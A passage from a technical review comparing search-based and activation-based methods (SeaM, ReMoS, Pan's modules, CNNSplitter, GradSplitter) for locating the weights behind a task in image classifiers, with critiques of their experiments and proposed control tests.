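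This way of scoring puts the original network at a disadvantage in the yes-or-no tasks. A picture counts as a "yes" only if the target class scores higher than all 99 others, so the network misses almost a third of the target pictures while rejecting nearly all the others. When half the test pictures are targets, a looser rule does much better. In Chen's collection, the correct class is among ResNet-20's five highest scores for 91.01% of pictures. If a "yes" only required the target class to be in the top five, the original would find 91.01% of the targets. It would wrongly accept (5 − 0.91)/99 = 4.1% of the other pictures, assuming that they come evenly from the other classes. Its accuracy would then be about 93.4%, higher than the 90.92% of SeaM's subnetworks. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the same rule gives 93.2%, against 92.93%. On these tasks, a different rule for reading the scores could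 therefore account for the whole gain without removing any weights.

The published figures don't allow the same calculation for the five-class tasks, which had the largest gain. The original network was wrong on 31.71% of the pictures, so a gain of 14.47 points means correcting about 46% of its errors. Limiting the choice to five classes would explain the entire gain if the right class had the highest score within its own group in that share of the errors, which seems quite possible. Qi and colleagues also trained new ResNet-20 networks from scratch, each on only five classes. Although each had seen only a twentieth of the classes, these networks reached 77.15%, well above the original's 68.29%, most likely because choosing among five classes is easier.

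The new networks are a fairer comparison for the subnetworks because both choose among the same classes. The subnetworks scored higher, with 82.76% against 77.15% on CIFAR-100 and 85.63% against 75.56% on ImageNet. The weights SeaM kept therefore hold something useful that the original network learned from its larger training set.

It is less clear how much of the accuracy comes from the choice of weights, because the head also learns during the search. The head has at most 0.43% as many weights as the original network, but it can combine the scores of all the original classes. For a picture of a boy, it could use the scores for classes outside the group as additional evidence. Qi and colleagues say the network fits the target task mainly because weights were removed. Testing this would require training the same head on the complete network and comparing the two accuracies, but they don't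 report this comparison.

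## Direct comparisons of the two approaches

A fair comparison would apply both approaches to the same trained network, let each remove the same number of weights, and measure how well the remaining weights perform the target task. Any difference in performance would then come from the choice of weights. Qi and colleagues compared their search tools with two activation-based methods, ReMoS and Pan's convolutional modules, but in each comparison the methods differed in more than how they chose what to remove.

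### SeaM and activation-based modules on ResNet-20

Qi and colleagues compared SeaM with Pan's method on ResNet-20, which appears in both studies. They ran the networks and modules that Pan had published, tested the modules on the yes-or-no task for each class, and counted the neurons the modules still used. For SeaM, they counted weights instead.

| Data and method | Share removed | Accuracy of original | Accuracy after removal | Change in points |
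|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Pan's modules | 14.33% of neurons | 92.85% | 91.81% | −1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, SeaM | 88.89% of weights | 95.64% | 95.81% | +0.17 |
| CIFAR-100, Pan's modules | 22.84% of neurons | 72.92% | 59.45% | −13.47 |
| CIFAR-100, SeaM | 89.29% of weights | 83.97% | 90.92% | +6.95 |

On average, the activation-based modules dropped 18.59% of the neurons, kept every convolutional weight and lost 7.25 points of accuracy. SeaM dropped about 89% of the weights and lost no accuracy. Qi and colleagues conclude that SeaM identifies the relevant weights more accurately, because activations are only indirectly related to accuracy. This experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true.

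The percentages measure different things. Pan's method would score 0% on a count of convolutional weights, and SeaM might score close to 0% on a count of neurons. A 3 × 3 × 16 filter has 144 weights, and if SeaM keeps only 16 of them, the filter still produces a value at every position in its channel. The figures 18.59% and 89% therefore don't show that SeaM found five times as much irrelevant material.

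The two methods also started from different networks. Pan's tool works with the programming library Keras, while SeaM works with PyTorch. Qi and colleagues tried converting the networks, but this lowered accuracy by 5 to 10%, so they used each method with its original networks. Pan's networks were less accurate to begin with. On CIFAR-10, SeaM's subnetworks were 4.0 points more accurate than Pan's modules, but SeaM's original network was already 2.8 points ahead. On CIFAR-100, the lead was 31.5 points, and the difference between the original networks accounts for about 11 of them.

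Both originals seem to have had the disadvantage described in the previous section, where a network outputs "yes" only if the target class scores higher than all the others. Pan's ResNet-20 classifies 46.3% of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly. By the same calculation as before, its expected yes-or-no accuracy is 72.9%, almost exactly the 72.92% in the table. SeaM's gains are therefore partly due to comparison with an original that was used badly. The modules did worse than even this weak baseline, which counts in SeaM's favour.

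Unlike Pan's method, which trains nothing, SeaM trains a head. The head learns where to draw the line between "yes" and "no", which matters a great deal in a yes-or-no test. In that test, Pan's CIFAR-100 modules scored 59.45%, when guessing would give 50%. Yet when Pan combined all the CIFAR-100 modules by voting, accuracy fell only from 46.3% to 45.6%. In a vote, a module that accepts too many pictures does little harm as long as the right module is more confident. The modules had probably kept much of the information needed to tell the classes apart, and a trained head might have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

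It is also possible that Qi and colleagues did not test Pan's preferred modules. Those modules had a Jaccard index of 0.75 with the full network on CIFAR-10 and 0.63 on CIFAR-100. Since a module is part of the full network, the index should equal the share of neurons kept, so the modules should have dropped 25% and 37% of the neurons, but Qi and colleagues counted 14% and 23%. Either the two studies count neurons differently or the published modules came from another version of the method.

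Given these differences, the comparison shows only that SeaM produced much sparser classifiers that worked well on their own, while Pan's modules, without further training, did not for CIFAR-100. Testing whether the recordings or the search better identified the relevant parts would require letting both choose among the same output positions of the same network, then training the same head on each result.

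### Module size and running time

The CNNSplitter study compares size and computation but not accuracy. Qi and colleagues inspected the published code and found that Pan and Rajan's fully connected modules need as much arithmetic as the full network, and that the later convolutional modules have as many weights as the full network. CNNSplitter's modules need 57.0% less arithmetic than the full network on average, and GradSplitter's need 53.2% less.

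These savings come from removing whole filters, whatever method selects them. Yu and colleagues also removed whole units, which they selected by multiplying activations by gradients, and shrank their network to about a fifth of its original size. Pan could not save anything this way because a filter must stay if the module needs any of its output positions.

In the GradSplitter study, Qi and colleagues also timed Pan's published modules on the CIFAR-10 test images. The full network took 2.2 seconds and the ten modules together took 4,542.6 seconds. The paper reports this as a 2,064.8% increase, but the modules took about 2,065 times as long. Running ten full-sized modules one after another should take only about ten times as long. The rest of the slowdown presumably comes from the code that sets the listed positions to zero after each layer.

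This is mostly a software problem. GradSplitter's search quickly switches channels on or off by multiplying them by 1 or 0, and the same method would work for single positions. When Qi and colleagues ran GradSplitter's modules one after another, they took about nine times as long as the full network. When run in parallel, the modules took 28.6% less time than the full network but used nearly eight times as much memory.

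Both studies also included a similar accuracy test, although neither set out to compare the results. Pan's mixed pairs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 modules were 12.06 points less accurate than new two-class networks. Qi and colleagues paired modules for a CIFAR-10 class with modules for an SVHN digit, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.46 points across 300 pairs.

GradSplitter's task was easier, however, because a photograph of a horse is easy to tell apart from a house number. The new networks reached about 99.8%, so a loss of 2.46 points means roughly ten times as many errors. Qi and colleagues also trained ten networks on each dataset and used the best of the ten modules for each class. Neither advantage is related to how GradSplitter finds its weights.

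### SeaM and ReMoS under the same fine-tuning

The comparison between SeaM and ReMoS is cleaner because Qi and colleagues applied both methods to the same two teachers, ResNet18 and ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and then fine-tuned the remaining weights in the same way. The five student datasets covered indoor scenes, birds, flowers, human actions and dogs. A third group of students kept all the teacher's weights and received ordinary fine-tuning.

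The main measure is the *defect inheritance rate*. An attacker who can read the teacher, but not the student, makes small changes to pictures from the student's task so that they mislead the teacher. The rate is the share of these altered pictures that the student gets wrong:

defect inheritance rate = (1/|S|) · Σ 1[f(x) ≠ y],

where S is the set of altered pictures, f(x) is the student's answer to an altered picture x, and y is the correct label. The bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a student misclassifies 160 of 1,000 altered pictures, its rate is 16%. Not all of these errors are inherited, since even a student trained from scratch gets some altered pictures wrong. Zhang and colleagues, who built ReMoS, treat such a student's rate as the lowest one can hope for.

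| Teacher | Method | Weights removed | Accuracy | Defect inheritance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 80% | 79% |
| ResNet18 | ReMoS | 10% | 74% | 40% |
| ResNet18 | SeaM | about 50% | 79% | 19% |
| ResNet50 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 85% | 66% |
| ResNet50 | ReMoS | 3% | 82% | 19% |
| ResNet50 | SeaM | about 50% | 84% | 14% |

Averaged over both teachers, ReMoS had a rate of 29% and an accuracy of 78%, while SeaM had a rate of 16% and an accuracy of 82%. Ordinary fine-tuning had an average rate of 73%. Qi and colleagues describe the fall from 73% to 16% as 57% fewer defects, but it is a fall of 57 percentage points, or 78%. They tested only adversarial images, not the backdoors and language models that Zhang and colleagues had also studied.

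Most of SeaM's advantage comes from ResNet18, where the ReMoS result is unusually poor. Zhang and colleagues had reported an average rate of 15% for ReMoS on this network, but Qi and colleagues measured 40%. They attribute the difference to dropout, which Zhang and colleagues had added during fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues repeated the experiment with dropout, the rates fell to 44% for ordinary fine-tuning, 20% for ReMoS and 12% for SeaM.

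The rerun confirms the order of the methods but cuts SeaM's lead from 21 points to 8. Dropout alone lowered the rate for ordinary fine-tuning by 35 points, more than the original difference between ReMoS and SeaM. The rerun also doesn't fully reproduce the published result, since ReMoS still had a rate of 20% instead of 15%.

Dividing each method's rate by the rate for ordinary fine-tuning makes the two studies easier to compare. Zhang and colleagues published these ratios for ReMoS, averaged over the five datasets. Dividing the rounded averages from Qi and colleagues' experiments gives approximate ratios for their study.

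| Method and study | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| ReMoS, reported by Zhang and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| ReMoS, run by Qi and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| ReMoS with dropout, run by Qi and colleagues | 0.45 | not reported |
| SeaM, run by Qi and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| SeaM with dropout, run by Qi and colleagues | 0.27 | not reported |

By this measure, SeaM did about as well as ReMoS did in its developers' own study. The same was true of accuracy. In that study, ReMoS lost less than 2% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, ReMoS lost about 7% on ResNet18 and 4% on ResNet50, while SeaM lost about 1% on each.

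The reason for the weaker ReMoS results is unclear. Qi and colleagues used the published ReMoS code, but its results depend on settings including the activation threshold and the share of weights to keep. Researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than someone else's, so SeaM may have had an advantage. An independent group could settle this by running both tools with equal effort on tuning.

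### Better choices or more deletions

Qi and colleagues attribute SeaM's lower defect rate to the larger number of weights it removes, whereas they attribute its advantage over Pan's modules to a more accurate choice of weights. An additional experiment on their project page supports the idea that the number of weights removed matters. They stopped the search on ResNet18 after it had removed 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% of the weights, then fine-tuned each result. The defect rate fell significantly as more weights were removed, while accuracy stayed roughly stable.

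The number of weights removed can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that removes the smallest 80% of the weights, and its students had 1.06 times the adversarial defect rate of ordinary fine-tuning. In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, ReMoS removed only 3% of ResNet50's weights, or about 750,000, and the rate fell from 66% to 19%. SeaM removed about 12.5 million, and the rate was only five points lower than with ReMoS.

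The likely reason is that ReMoS is designed to favour removing large weights, each of which affects the network more than a small one. The comparison with the method that removes small weights is inexact, because that method repairs the student after fine-tuning, while ReMoS acts before it. Still, the results suggest that the size of the removed weights matters as well as their number.

They also show a problem with using the defect inheritance rate to judge how well a method locates weights. The attacker designs the altered pictures to fool the teacher, so the pictures should work less well on a student whose weights differ more from the teacher's. A student trained from scratch shares none of the teacher's weights and has the lowest rate, even though no method was used to locate weights. A method can therefore lower the rate by deleting weights that the student task needs, if fine-tuning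 replaces them. Accuracy after fine-tuning may not reveal such mistakes.

It would help to compare ReMoS and SeaM with the same share of weights removed, for example 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, using the same teachers and the same fine-tuning. This is possible because ReMoS has a setting for the share of weights it keeps, and the published SeaM code can stop the search at a chosen share.

If ReMoS matched SeaM with 50% of the weights removed, SeaM's advantage in the original experiment would have come from removing more weights. If ReMoS's accuracy dropped well below SeaM's, this would suggest that coverage identifies a few safe deletions but ranks the remaining weights badly. SeaM has no published results at 10% and could do worse than ReMoS there. In that case, each method would be better for a different purpose.

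Such an experiment would be more informative about location if it included a random control, missing from the ReMoS study, that removes the same number of weights from each layer. It would also help to measure accuracy before fine-tuning, with only a new head trained on the frozen weights. Because the ReMoS score also depends on the size of the weights, showing what the activations contribute would require a version of the score that uses coverage alone.

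### The cost of searching

Recording activations is much faster than searching. CNNSplitter does both, first recording activations to group the filters and then searching over the groups. Qi and colleagues report that the recording took 30 to 60 seconds. The search took 79 to 185 generations of 80 to 95 seconds each to find its best modules, or roughly two to four hours. This was about 125 to 490 times as long as the recording, depending on the network and dataset.

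| Procedure | What one run covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Activation scores in CNNSplitter | all ten classes | 30–60 seconds |
| Search in CNNSplitter | all ten classes | about 2–4 hours |
| Search in GradSplitter | all ten classes | 67–138 minutes |
| Recording and scoring in ReMoS | one student task | several minutes |
| Search in SeaM, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | one class | 4 seconds per round |

GradSplitter is faster than CNNSplitter, but it still needs 145 passes through the training pictures, whereas a recording needs one.

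The difference in computation grows with the number of classes, because one recording of activations covers them all, while SeaM needs a new search for each target task. Qi and colleagues report that the retention rate falls quickly in the first 50 to 100 rounds and then gradually levels off. If a search takes 300 rounds of four seconds each, one class takes 20 minutes and a hundred classes take about 33 hours. Qi and colleagues did not make yes-or-no subnetworks for the 1,000 ImageNet classes because this would have taken too much computation.

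Whether the extra time matters depends on what comes afterwards. In the ReMoS experiments, Zhang and colleagues needed up to 50 minutes of fine-tuning to reach the best accuracy on indoor scenes and up to 100 minutes on birds, so saving a few minutes on selection makes little difference. A long search can also be worthwhile for a developer who extracts a classifier once and runs it millions of times, if the result is smaller. But someone who wants a rough map of every class in a large network may have no practical alternative to activation recordings.

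Choosing a cut-off for recorded activations also takes some testing, but the search is much smaller than in the accuracy-driven approach because it covers a few points along one ranking instead of a separate choice for every weight.

Both approaches are also alternatives to training a new network. The abstract of Pan's study in the programme of the software engineering conference ICSE reports that training from scratch produced about 37 times as much carbon dioxide as reusing and replacing modules. Qi and colleagues calculate that searching one CIFAR-10 network and one SVHN network with GradSplitter takes 146 minutes and provides modules for 100 two-class tasks, while training 100 new networks would take 250 minutes.

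That calculation leaves out most of the searching behind their accuracy figures, which come from the best modules of ten networks per dataset. Searching all twenty networks would take about 1,460 minutes, nearly six times as long as training the 100 new networks, which were also more accurate. For small networks like these, saving time is therefore a weak reason to search for weights, unless the developer lacks the training images or already has the modules.

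## When a search finds a solution the network did not use

SeaM rewards a subnetwork for classifying the target pictures correctly with few weights. The reward doesn't depend on how the complete network classifies the same pictures, so the search could return a subnetwork that does the job in some other way. This is the main objection to treating the result of a search as the part responsible for a task. It rests on three premises:

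1. The search judges a subnetwork by its performance alone, after everything else is gone.
2. A large network contains a vast number of subnetworks, and many of them may be able to perform the task.
3. Removing weights changes the inputs of the neurons that remain, so these neurons can start to compute something new.

If all three premises hold, good performance does not prove that the complete network relied on the subnetwork. The premise about how the search judges subnetworks follows from the search objective, but the other two need evidence.

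Four neurons are enough to show what could go wrong. Suppose that neurons p and q both have the value 2 on some picture. They feed two further neurons,

r = max(0, q) and s = max(0, p − 2q),

and the class score is r + s. In the complete network r is 2 and s is max(0, 2 − 4) = 0, so the whole score of 2 comes from q by way of r. If a search removes q and r, s becomes max(0, 2) = 2 and the score is 2 again. The subnetwork of p and s reproduces the output exactly, yet removing p and s from the complete network would not have changed the score at all.

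A search that returns p and s gives a wrong answer, which is worse than the ambiguity between h2 and h3 in the four-unit network. Both h2 and h3 raise the score in the complete network, so a search that returns only h2 gives an incomplete answer.

### Masks on untrained networks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that choosing a mask can greatly improve an untrained network's accuracy. Masking can therefore do more than uncover what training put into a network.

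Zhou, Lan and colleagues studied an existing pruning procedure in which a researcher trains a network, removes the smallest weights, returns the others to their random starting values and trains again. This usually works better if the removed weights are held at zero than if they are held at their own starting values. The researchers suspected that this was because most of these weights had been moving towards zero during training. To test this, they froze a removed weight at zero only if training had moved it towards zero. The networks did as well as before when few weights were removed, and better when many were. Zeroing the same number of removed weights at random did significantly worse. They concluded that masking, which sets weights to zero, is a kind of training because it moves weights the way training would have moved them.

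They then left all the weights at their random starting values and applied only a mask. With no mask or a random one, such a network classifies about 10% of handwritten digits correctly, which is the chance rate. They first took masks from a trained copy of the network, keeping weights that had ended up large without changing sign. Next they learned the masks directly by giving each weight a probability of being kept and training those probabilities. In another version, they multiplied the kept weights in each layer by a common factor to make up for the missing ones.

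| Network and data | Mask from a trained copy | Learned mask | Learned mask, rescaled | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Giving all the weights in a layer the same size and keeping only their random signs raised the best results slightly, to 98.0% on digits and 76.5% on CIFAR-10. The masks for the two larger convolutional networks also overfitted, as trained weights do, so Zhou, Lan and colleagues had to stop training early.

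Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. Their method gives every weight a score, keeps the highest-scoring share of each layer and updates the scores with the straight-through estimator, much as SeaM updates its relevance values. In a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that reached 73.3% accuracy with 30% of the weights. A trained ResNet-34 has the same accuracy and slightly more weights (21.8 million against 20.6 million). *Masked Random Noise for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (2024) cites such experiments and later theory as evidence that masking a random network can be as effective as training it. This slightly overstates the ImageNet result, because a trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%.

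Ramanujan and colleagues explain the result by counting. Let q be the probability that a given subnetwork happens to have weights close enough to those of a good network, and let S be the number of subnetworks. The chance that none of them is good enough is then

(1 − q)ˢ.

If q is one in a million and there are ten million subnetworks, the formula gives about 0.005%. It treats subnetworks as independent although they share weights, so it is more an intuition than a proof. Still, the experiments fit it fairly well. Accuracy was highest when the mask kept 30–70% of the weights, the range with the most possible masks. Widening the network while keeping the subnetwork the same size also improved accuracy.

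SeaM keeps only about a tenth of the weights, which gives it fewer ways to build a solution. But its tasks have far fewer classes than ImageNet, and the number of possible masks is still very large. There are about 2¹³⁶'⁰⁰⁰ ways to keep 30,000 of ResNet-20's 270,000 weights, compared with 2⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures "yes" or "no". A sparse mask could therefore hold a lot of information from the search's training pictures.

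### New tasks for a fixed network

Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, deliberately used masks to teach a network new tasks. They froze the weights of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, then learned a mask and a new output layer for each task. Masking can create many filters from one. For example, the weights (0.1, 0.9, −0.5, 1) can become (0, 0.9, −0.5, 0) or (0.1, 0, 0, 1), which respond to quite different inputs.

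The table gives the error rates. For comparison, Mallya and colleagues also trained the output layer without a mask and fine-tuned a separate copy of the whole network.

| New task | Output layer only | Output layer and mask | Fine-tuned network | Weights removed by the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kinds of bird | 36.49% | 20.99% | 21.30% | 14.09% |
| 196 kinds of car | 54.66% | 11.87% | 12.49% | 17.03% |
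| 102 kinds of flower | 20.01% | 7.19% | 7.35% | 4.51% |
| 195 painters | 49.53% | 29.91% | 29.84% | 34.14% |
| 250 kinds of object in sketches | 58.53% | 22.70% | 23.54% | 27.23% |

The masks did about as well as fine-tuning. The column for the output layer alone shows that the new layer doesn't explain this, and the SeaM experiments lack this kind of comparison. The painter task is the most telling case because the network had learned to recognise objects in photographs and had never been trained to tell one painter from another. A researcher who assumed that the mask shows where the network's existing abilities are located would still conclude that about two thirds of the network's weights were "the weights for recognising painters".

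The trained weights still matter. When Mallya and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50, the error on cars was 10.38% with ImageNet weights and 77.79% with random ones. The masks on the trained network mostly recombined features it had already learned. On sketches, however, a mask on the random network gave a lower error (43.75%) than a new output layer on the trained one (49.14%).

### Neurons that were silent in the complete network

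These experiments show that a mask can build a solution. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, looked for signs of this in ordinary trained classifiers. They studied single pictures. Earlier researchers had looked for the "critical pathway" of a picture x by solving

minimise L(Φ(x), Φ(x; m ⊙ a)), keeping at most κ neurons.

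Here Φ(x) is the network's response, a is the list of its activations, m is a mask over neurons, and L measures how far the masked response is from the original. One method preserved VGG-16's predictions at about 87% sparsity.

Khakzar and colleagues argue that a solution to this problem need not be critical to anything. In a ReLU network, an active neuron indicates that some feature is present in the picture, and a neuron at zero indicates its absence. An inactive neuron contributes nothing to the original response, but it may be inactive only because active neurons with negative weights hold its input below zero. Once a search removes those neurons, the input can rise above zero and the inactive neuron becomes active, as s did when q was removed. A pathway that depends on neurons activated in this way is a result of the removal.

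To show that the objective allows this, they built a greedy search designed to go wrong. It scores every neuron by the size of its activation times its gradient, removes the neuron with the lowest non-zero score, recalculates the scores and repeats. Silent neurons, which score zero and would normally be removed first, therefore stay in the network until they become active.

Khakzar and colleagues also tested distillation-guided routing, the published method behind the 87% figure. It multiplies each activation by a gate and adjusts the gates to minimise the change in the response plus a penalty on the sum of the gates. Its developers started all gates at 1, which leaves the network intact at first. Khakzar and colleagues also tried random starting values between 0 and 1.

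These searches ran on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images. At 90% sparsity, about 69% of the neurons selected by the greedy search had been inactive in the complete network, compared with about 8% for the published method with all gates starting at 1. When the gates started at random values, the published method's selection differed much more from the set of neurons that had originally been active.

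They then generated pictures that produce the strongest response when only the selected neurons are active. For a photograph of figs, at 98% sparsity, the neurons selected by their contribution to the response produced pictures with recognisable figs. The greedy search and the randomly started method produced pictures close to noise, while the method started at 1 again did better.

The 69% figure proves that preserving the output is not enough, but it is weak evidence of how often searches go wrong in practice, because this search was built to go wrong. The 8% figure is a better guide, and it is fairly low. SeaM also starts from the complete network, which probably helps it in the same way. While a neuron is silent on a picture, that picture's cross-entropy gradient is zero for every weight leading into or out of the neuron. Only the size penalty then acts on those weights, and it pushes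 towards removing them.

Khakzar and colleagues recommend selecting neurons by activation times gradient or by integrated gradients. Neither score can select a silent neuron, because both multiply by the activation, which is zero. Average activation and coverage counts can't select one either. This follows from the formulas, so it isn't evidence that the scores find the right neurons. They can still select active neurons that don't matter, as average activation does with h1. A search could also avoid silent neurons by excluding any neuron that was silent in the complete network.

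It is uncertain how far the result applies to whole classes. A mask for one picture has to reproduce only one response, which leaves room for many accidental solutions. A mask for "cat" has to accept thousands of different cats and reject dogs and ships, which would rule out most of those solutions. But the measurement would also be less useful for a class. A neuron that is silent on one cat may fire on the next, so hardly any neuron is silent for the whole class, and a low share of silent neurons would no longer be reassuring. Comparing each kept neuron's activation before and after the removal, picture by picture, would be a better test.

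### Many subnetworks for one task

The objection also assumes that many subnetworks can do the task. In very small networks, researchers can count them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of a network are *identifiable*, in the statistical sense that the evidence allows only one answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested its subnetworks one by one and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own.

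Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and examined its last layers, which are just as small. These contained 3,209 valid subnetworks. The counts probably exaggerate the variety, since a working subnetwork often still works with a superfluous connection added. But they report that keeping only the sparsest subnetworks still left more than one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of possible explanations, up to about four tasks. This suggests that a classifier with many classes may allow fewer explanations than an XOR network, although a ResNet has too many subnetworks to check this by counting them.

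Recent work on language models finds alternative solutions in much larger networks. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step riddles, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote them with the values they had when the model was asked about the hero, which usually changed the model's preferred answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 3 of 10 riddles for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was low, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the results.

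A search's settings also affect its result. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched the language model GPT-2 small for the connections behind a single grammatical task, using thousands of combinations of settings from published tools. The median overlap between two results was 4%. About 48% of the results placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. The overlap was low partly because the results ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and sets of those two sizes can overlap by at most 0.1%. When Mahale compared results of equal size, the conclusions about location were more stable than those from random selections but still differed in 27% of pairs.

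None of these studies shows that image classifiers behave the same way, and a network with several working subnetworks may use all of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. So when alternatives exist, the subnetwork a search returns may or may not be one the network uses, and good performance isn't enough to tell which.

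### When a working subnetwork is enough

This may not matter to the developer of the fire alarm, who only needs a sufficient set. Méloux and colleagues accept a similar argument about explanations in general, that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control what the network does.

This is a good defence of reuse, but Qi and colleagues also write that SeaM accurately identifies the relevant weights. That is a claim about the original network, and the subnetwork's accuracy can't establish it. The claim matters to anyone who wants to delete a faulty class, because deleting p and s would leave the fault in place.

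How the subnetwork works may matter a little even when the goal is reuse. A neuron that becomes active only after part of the network is removed receives inputs that it didn't receive in training, and its behaviour on unusual images may be hard to predict. Khakzar and colleagues suggest on similar grounds that researchers may need to re-examine the reliability of pruned networks.

### Controls that separate finding from building

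The most direct control is to run the same search on a network of the same design with random weights, keeping the head and retention rate the same. The resulting accuracy shows how much the search can build without help from trained weights. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) made a similar comparison by searching for masks in trained and random language models. On the random models, masks did much worse at two of the tasks than a small added network that takes the model's activations as input, which suggests that masks are less able to learn those tasks by themselves. The kept weights were also spread evenly over the layers of the random model but concentrated in particular layers of the trained one.

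The random weights should be similar in magnitude to the trained ones. Ramanujan and colleagues got 73.3% accuracy from the Wide ResNet-50 when all the weights in a layer had the same magnitude and 67.95% when the magnitudes varied, so a badly chosen distribution could lower the baseline's accuracy. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer would avoid this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes randomising one block of the network at a time or using a partly trained copy, which would show what each stage of training contributes.

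To control for the head's effect, a researcher can train it on the complete network and freeze it before searching for the mask. The head then can't adapt to what the mask leaves. If the target classes are among the original ones, it is simpler to add no head and compare the original class scores.

Repeating the search shows whether it finds the same weights each time. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained three copies of each image network and ran the mask search three times on each copy for every rule they wanted to locate. Overlap between runs should be compared with the overlap between random masks, because two random masks that each keep 10% of the weights have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.1/1.9 = 0.05. The random masks should keep as many weights in each layer as the masks from the search, since masks that favour the same layers overlap more for that reason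 alone. Varying more than the random seed also helps. In Mahale's study, fixing the seed, which determined the sample of prompts, barely changed how often conclusions disagreed, but fixing the performance measure reduced disagreement from 73% to 59%. Stable results can still be wrong if every run has the same bias towards an easily built solution.

Qi and colleagues tested on unseen pictures, which detects masks that have memorised the pictures used in the search. This test can't detect a solution that the search built if that solution generalises, and the subnetworks found in random networks generalised well.

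It also helps to replace activations instead of only removing them. Yavuz found 12 neurons whose zeroing cut a language model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did nothing. But giving the 12 neurons their values from other questions had almost no effect, because those values hardly varied. The model depended on the neurons even though they carried no detectable information about the particular question. The equivalent test for an image classifier would be to give the selected neurons their values from a picture of another class and see whether the answer changes.

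Finally, a subnetwork that the complete network uses should tend to make the same mistakes as the complete network. Suppose both are right on 90% of the pictures. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 1% of pictures, but if the subnetwork were faithful, that figure would be closer to 10%. Some pictures are hard for every classifier, so this overlap should be compared with the overlap between the complete network and a separately trained network of similar accuracy. All the networks must choose among the same classes. This check is especially relevant to SeaM, whose subnetworks were more accurate than the original and so can't have reproduced all its errors.

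Agreement on one picture is weak evidence. The subnetwork of p and s matches the complete network when both inputs are 2, but on a picture where p is 2 and q is 1, the complete network's score falls to 1 while the subnetwork still gives 2.

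## Tests in which the responsible weights are known in advance

Removal tests tend to favour the method that shares their definition of relevance. In the four-unit network, a test that keeps only the selected units favours h2 over the pair of h2 and h3, because h2 alone is just as accurate with fewer units, while a test that removes the selected units favours the pair. A search for small sufficient sets will usually do better on the first kind of test, and a search for necessary sets on the second.

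Researchers can avoid this circularity by planting a behaviour in a network and testing whether each method can find it. They know which behaviour they planted, and in some studies they also know which weights hold it, so they can count how many of those weights a method finds.

### Memorised images

Maini and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 after giving 10% of the training pictures a random wrong label. A network can reproduce such a label only by memorising the picture, so the researchers knew which answers were memorised, but not where the network stored them.

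For each picture, they searched for the unit whose removal would most raise the loss on that picture while raising the average loss on a random batch as little as possible. They estimated both effects from gradients, zeroed the unit and repeated the search until the network's prediction changed. To keep the search from relying on the network's sensitivity to tiny changes, they averaged its predictions over five noisy copies of the picture.

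Mislabelled pictures required the removal of 5.1 units on average, compared with 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Accuracy on the remaining training pictures was also about 10% higher after the removals for mislabelled pictures than after those for correctly labelled ones. The critical units were spread across many layers, with a similar distribution for both groups.

Removing a small fraction of the units that store a memory can be enough to break it. A dog labelled "ship" still looks like a dog, so the memory has to outweigh the ordinary evidence for "dog", and losing a small part of it may be enough to change the answer back to "dog". To change the answer for a correctly labelled dog, the search has to overcome that evidence, and it can't freely remove dog features because the network needs them to classify other dogs in the random batch. Another experiment by Maini and colleagues also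 suggests that memories are stored more widely. They reset one layer at a time and retrained it on correctly labelled pictures only. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, so the other layers held enough information to reproduce them.

Maini and colleagues then changed the training to choose where memorisation would occur. In their *example-tied dropout*, a fixed share of each layer's units is always on. The rest are memorisation units, and each training picture switches on only its own small subset of them. After training, they removed all the memorisation units.

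| Data | Mislabelled training pictures given their wrong label | Accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
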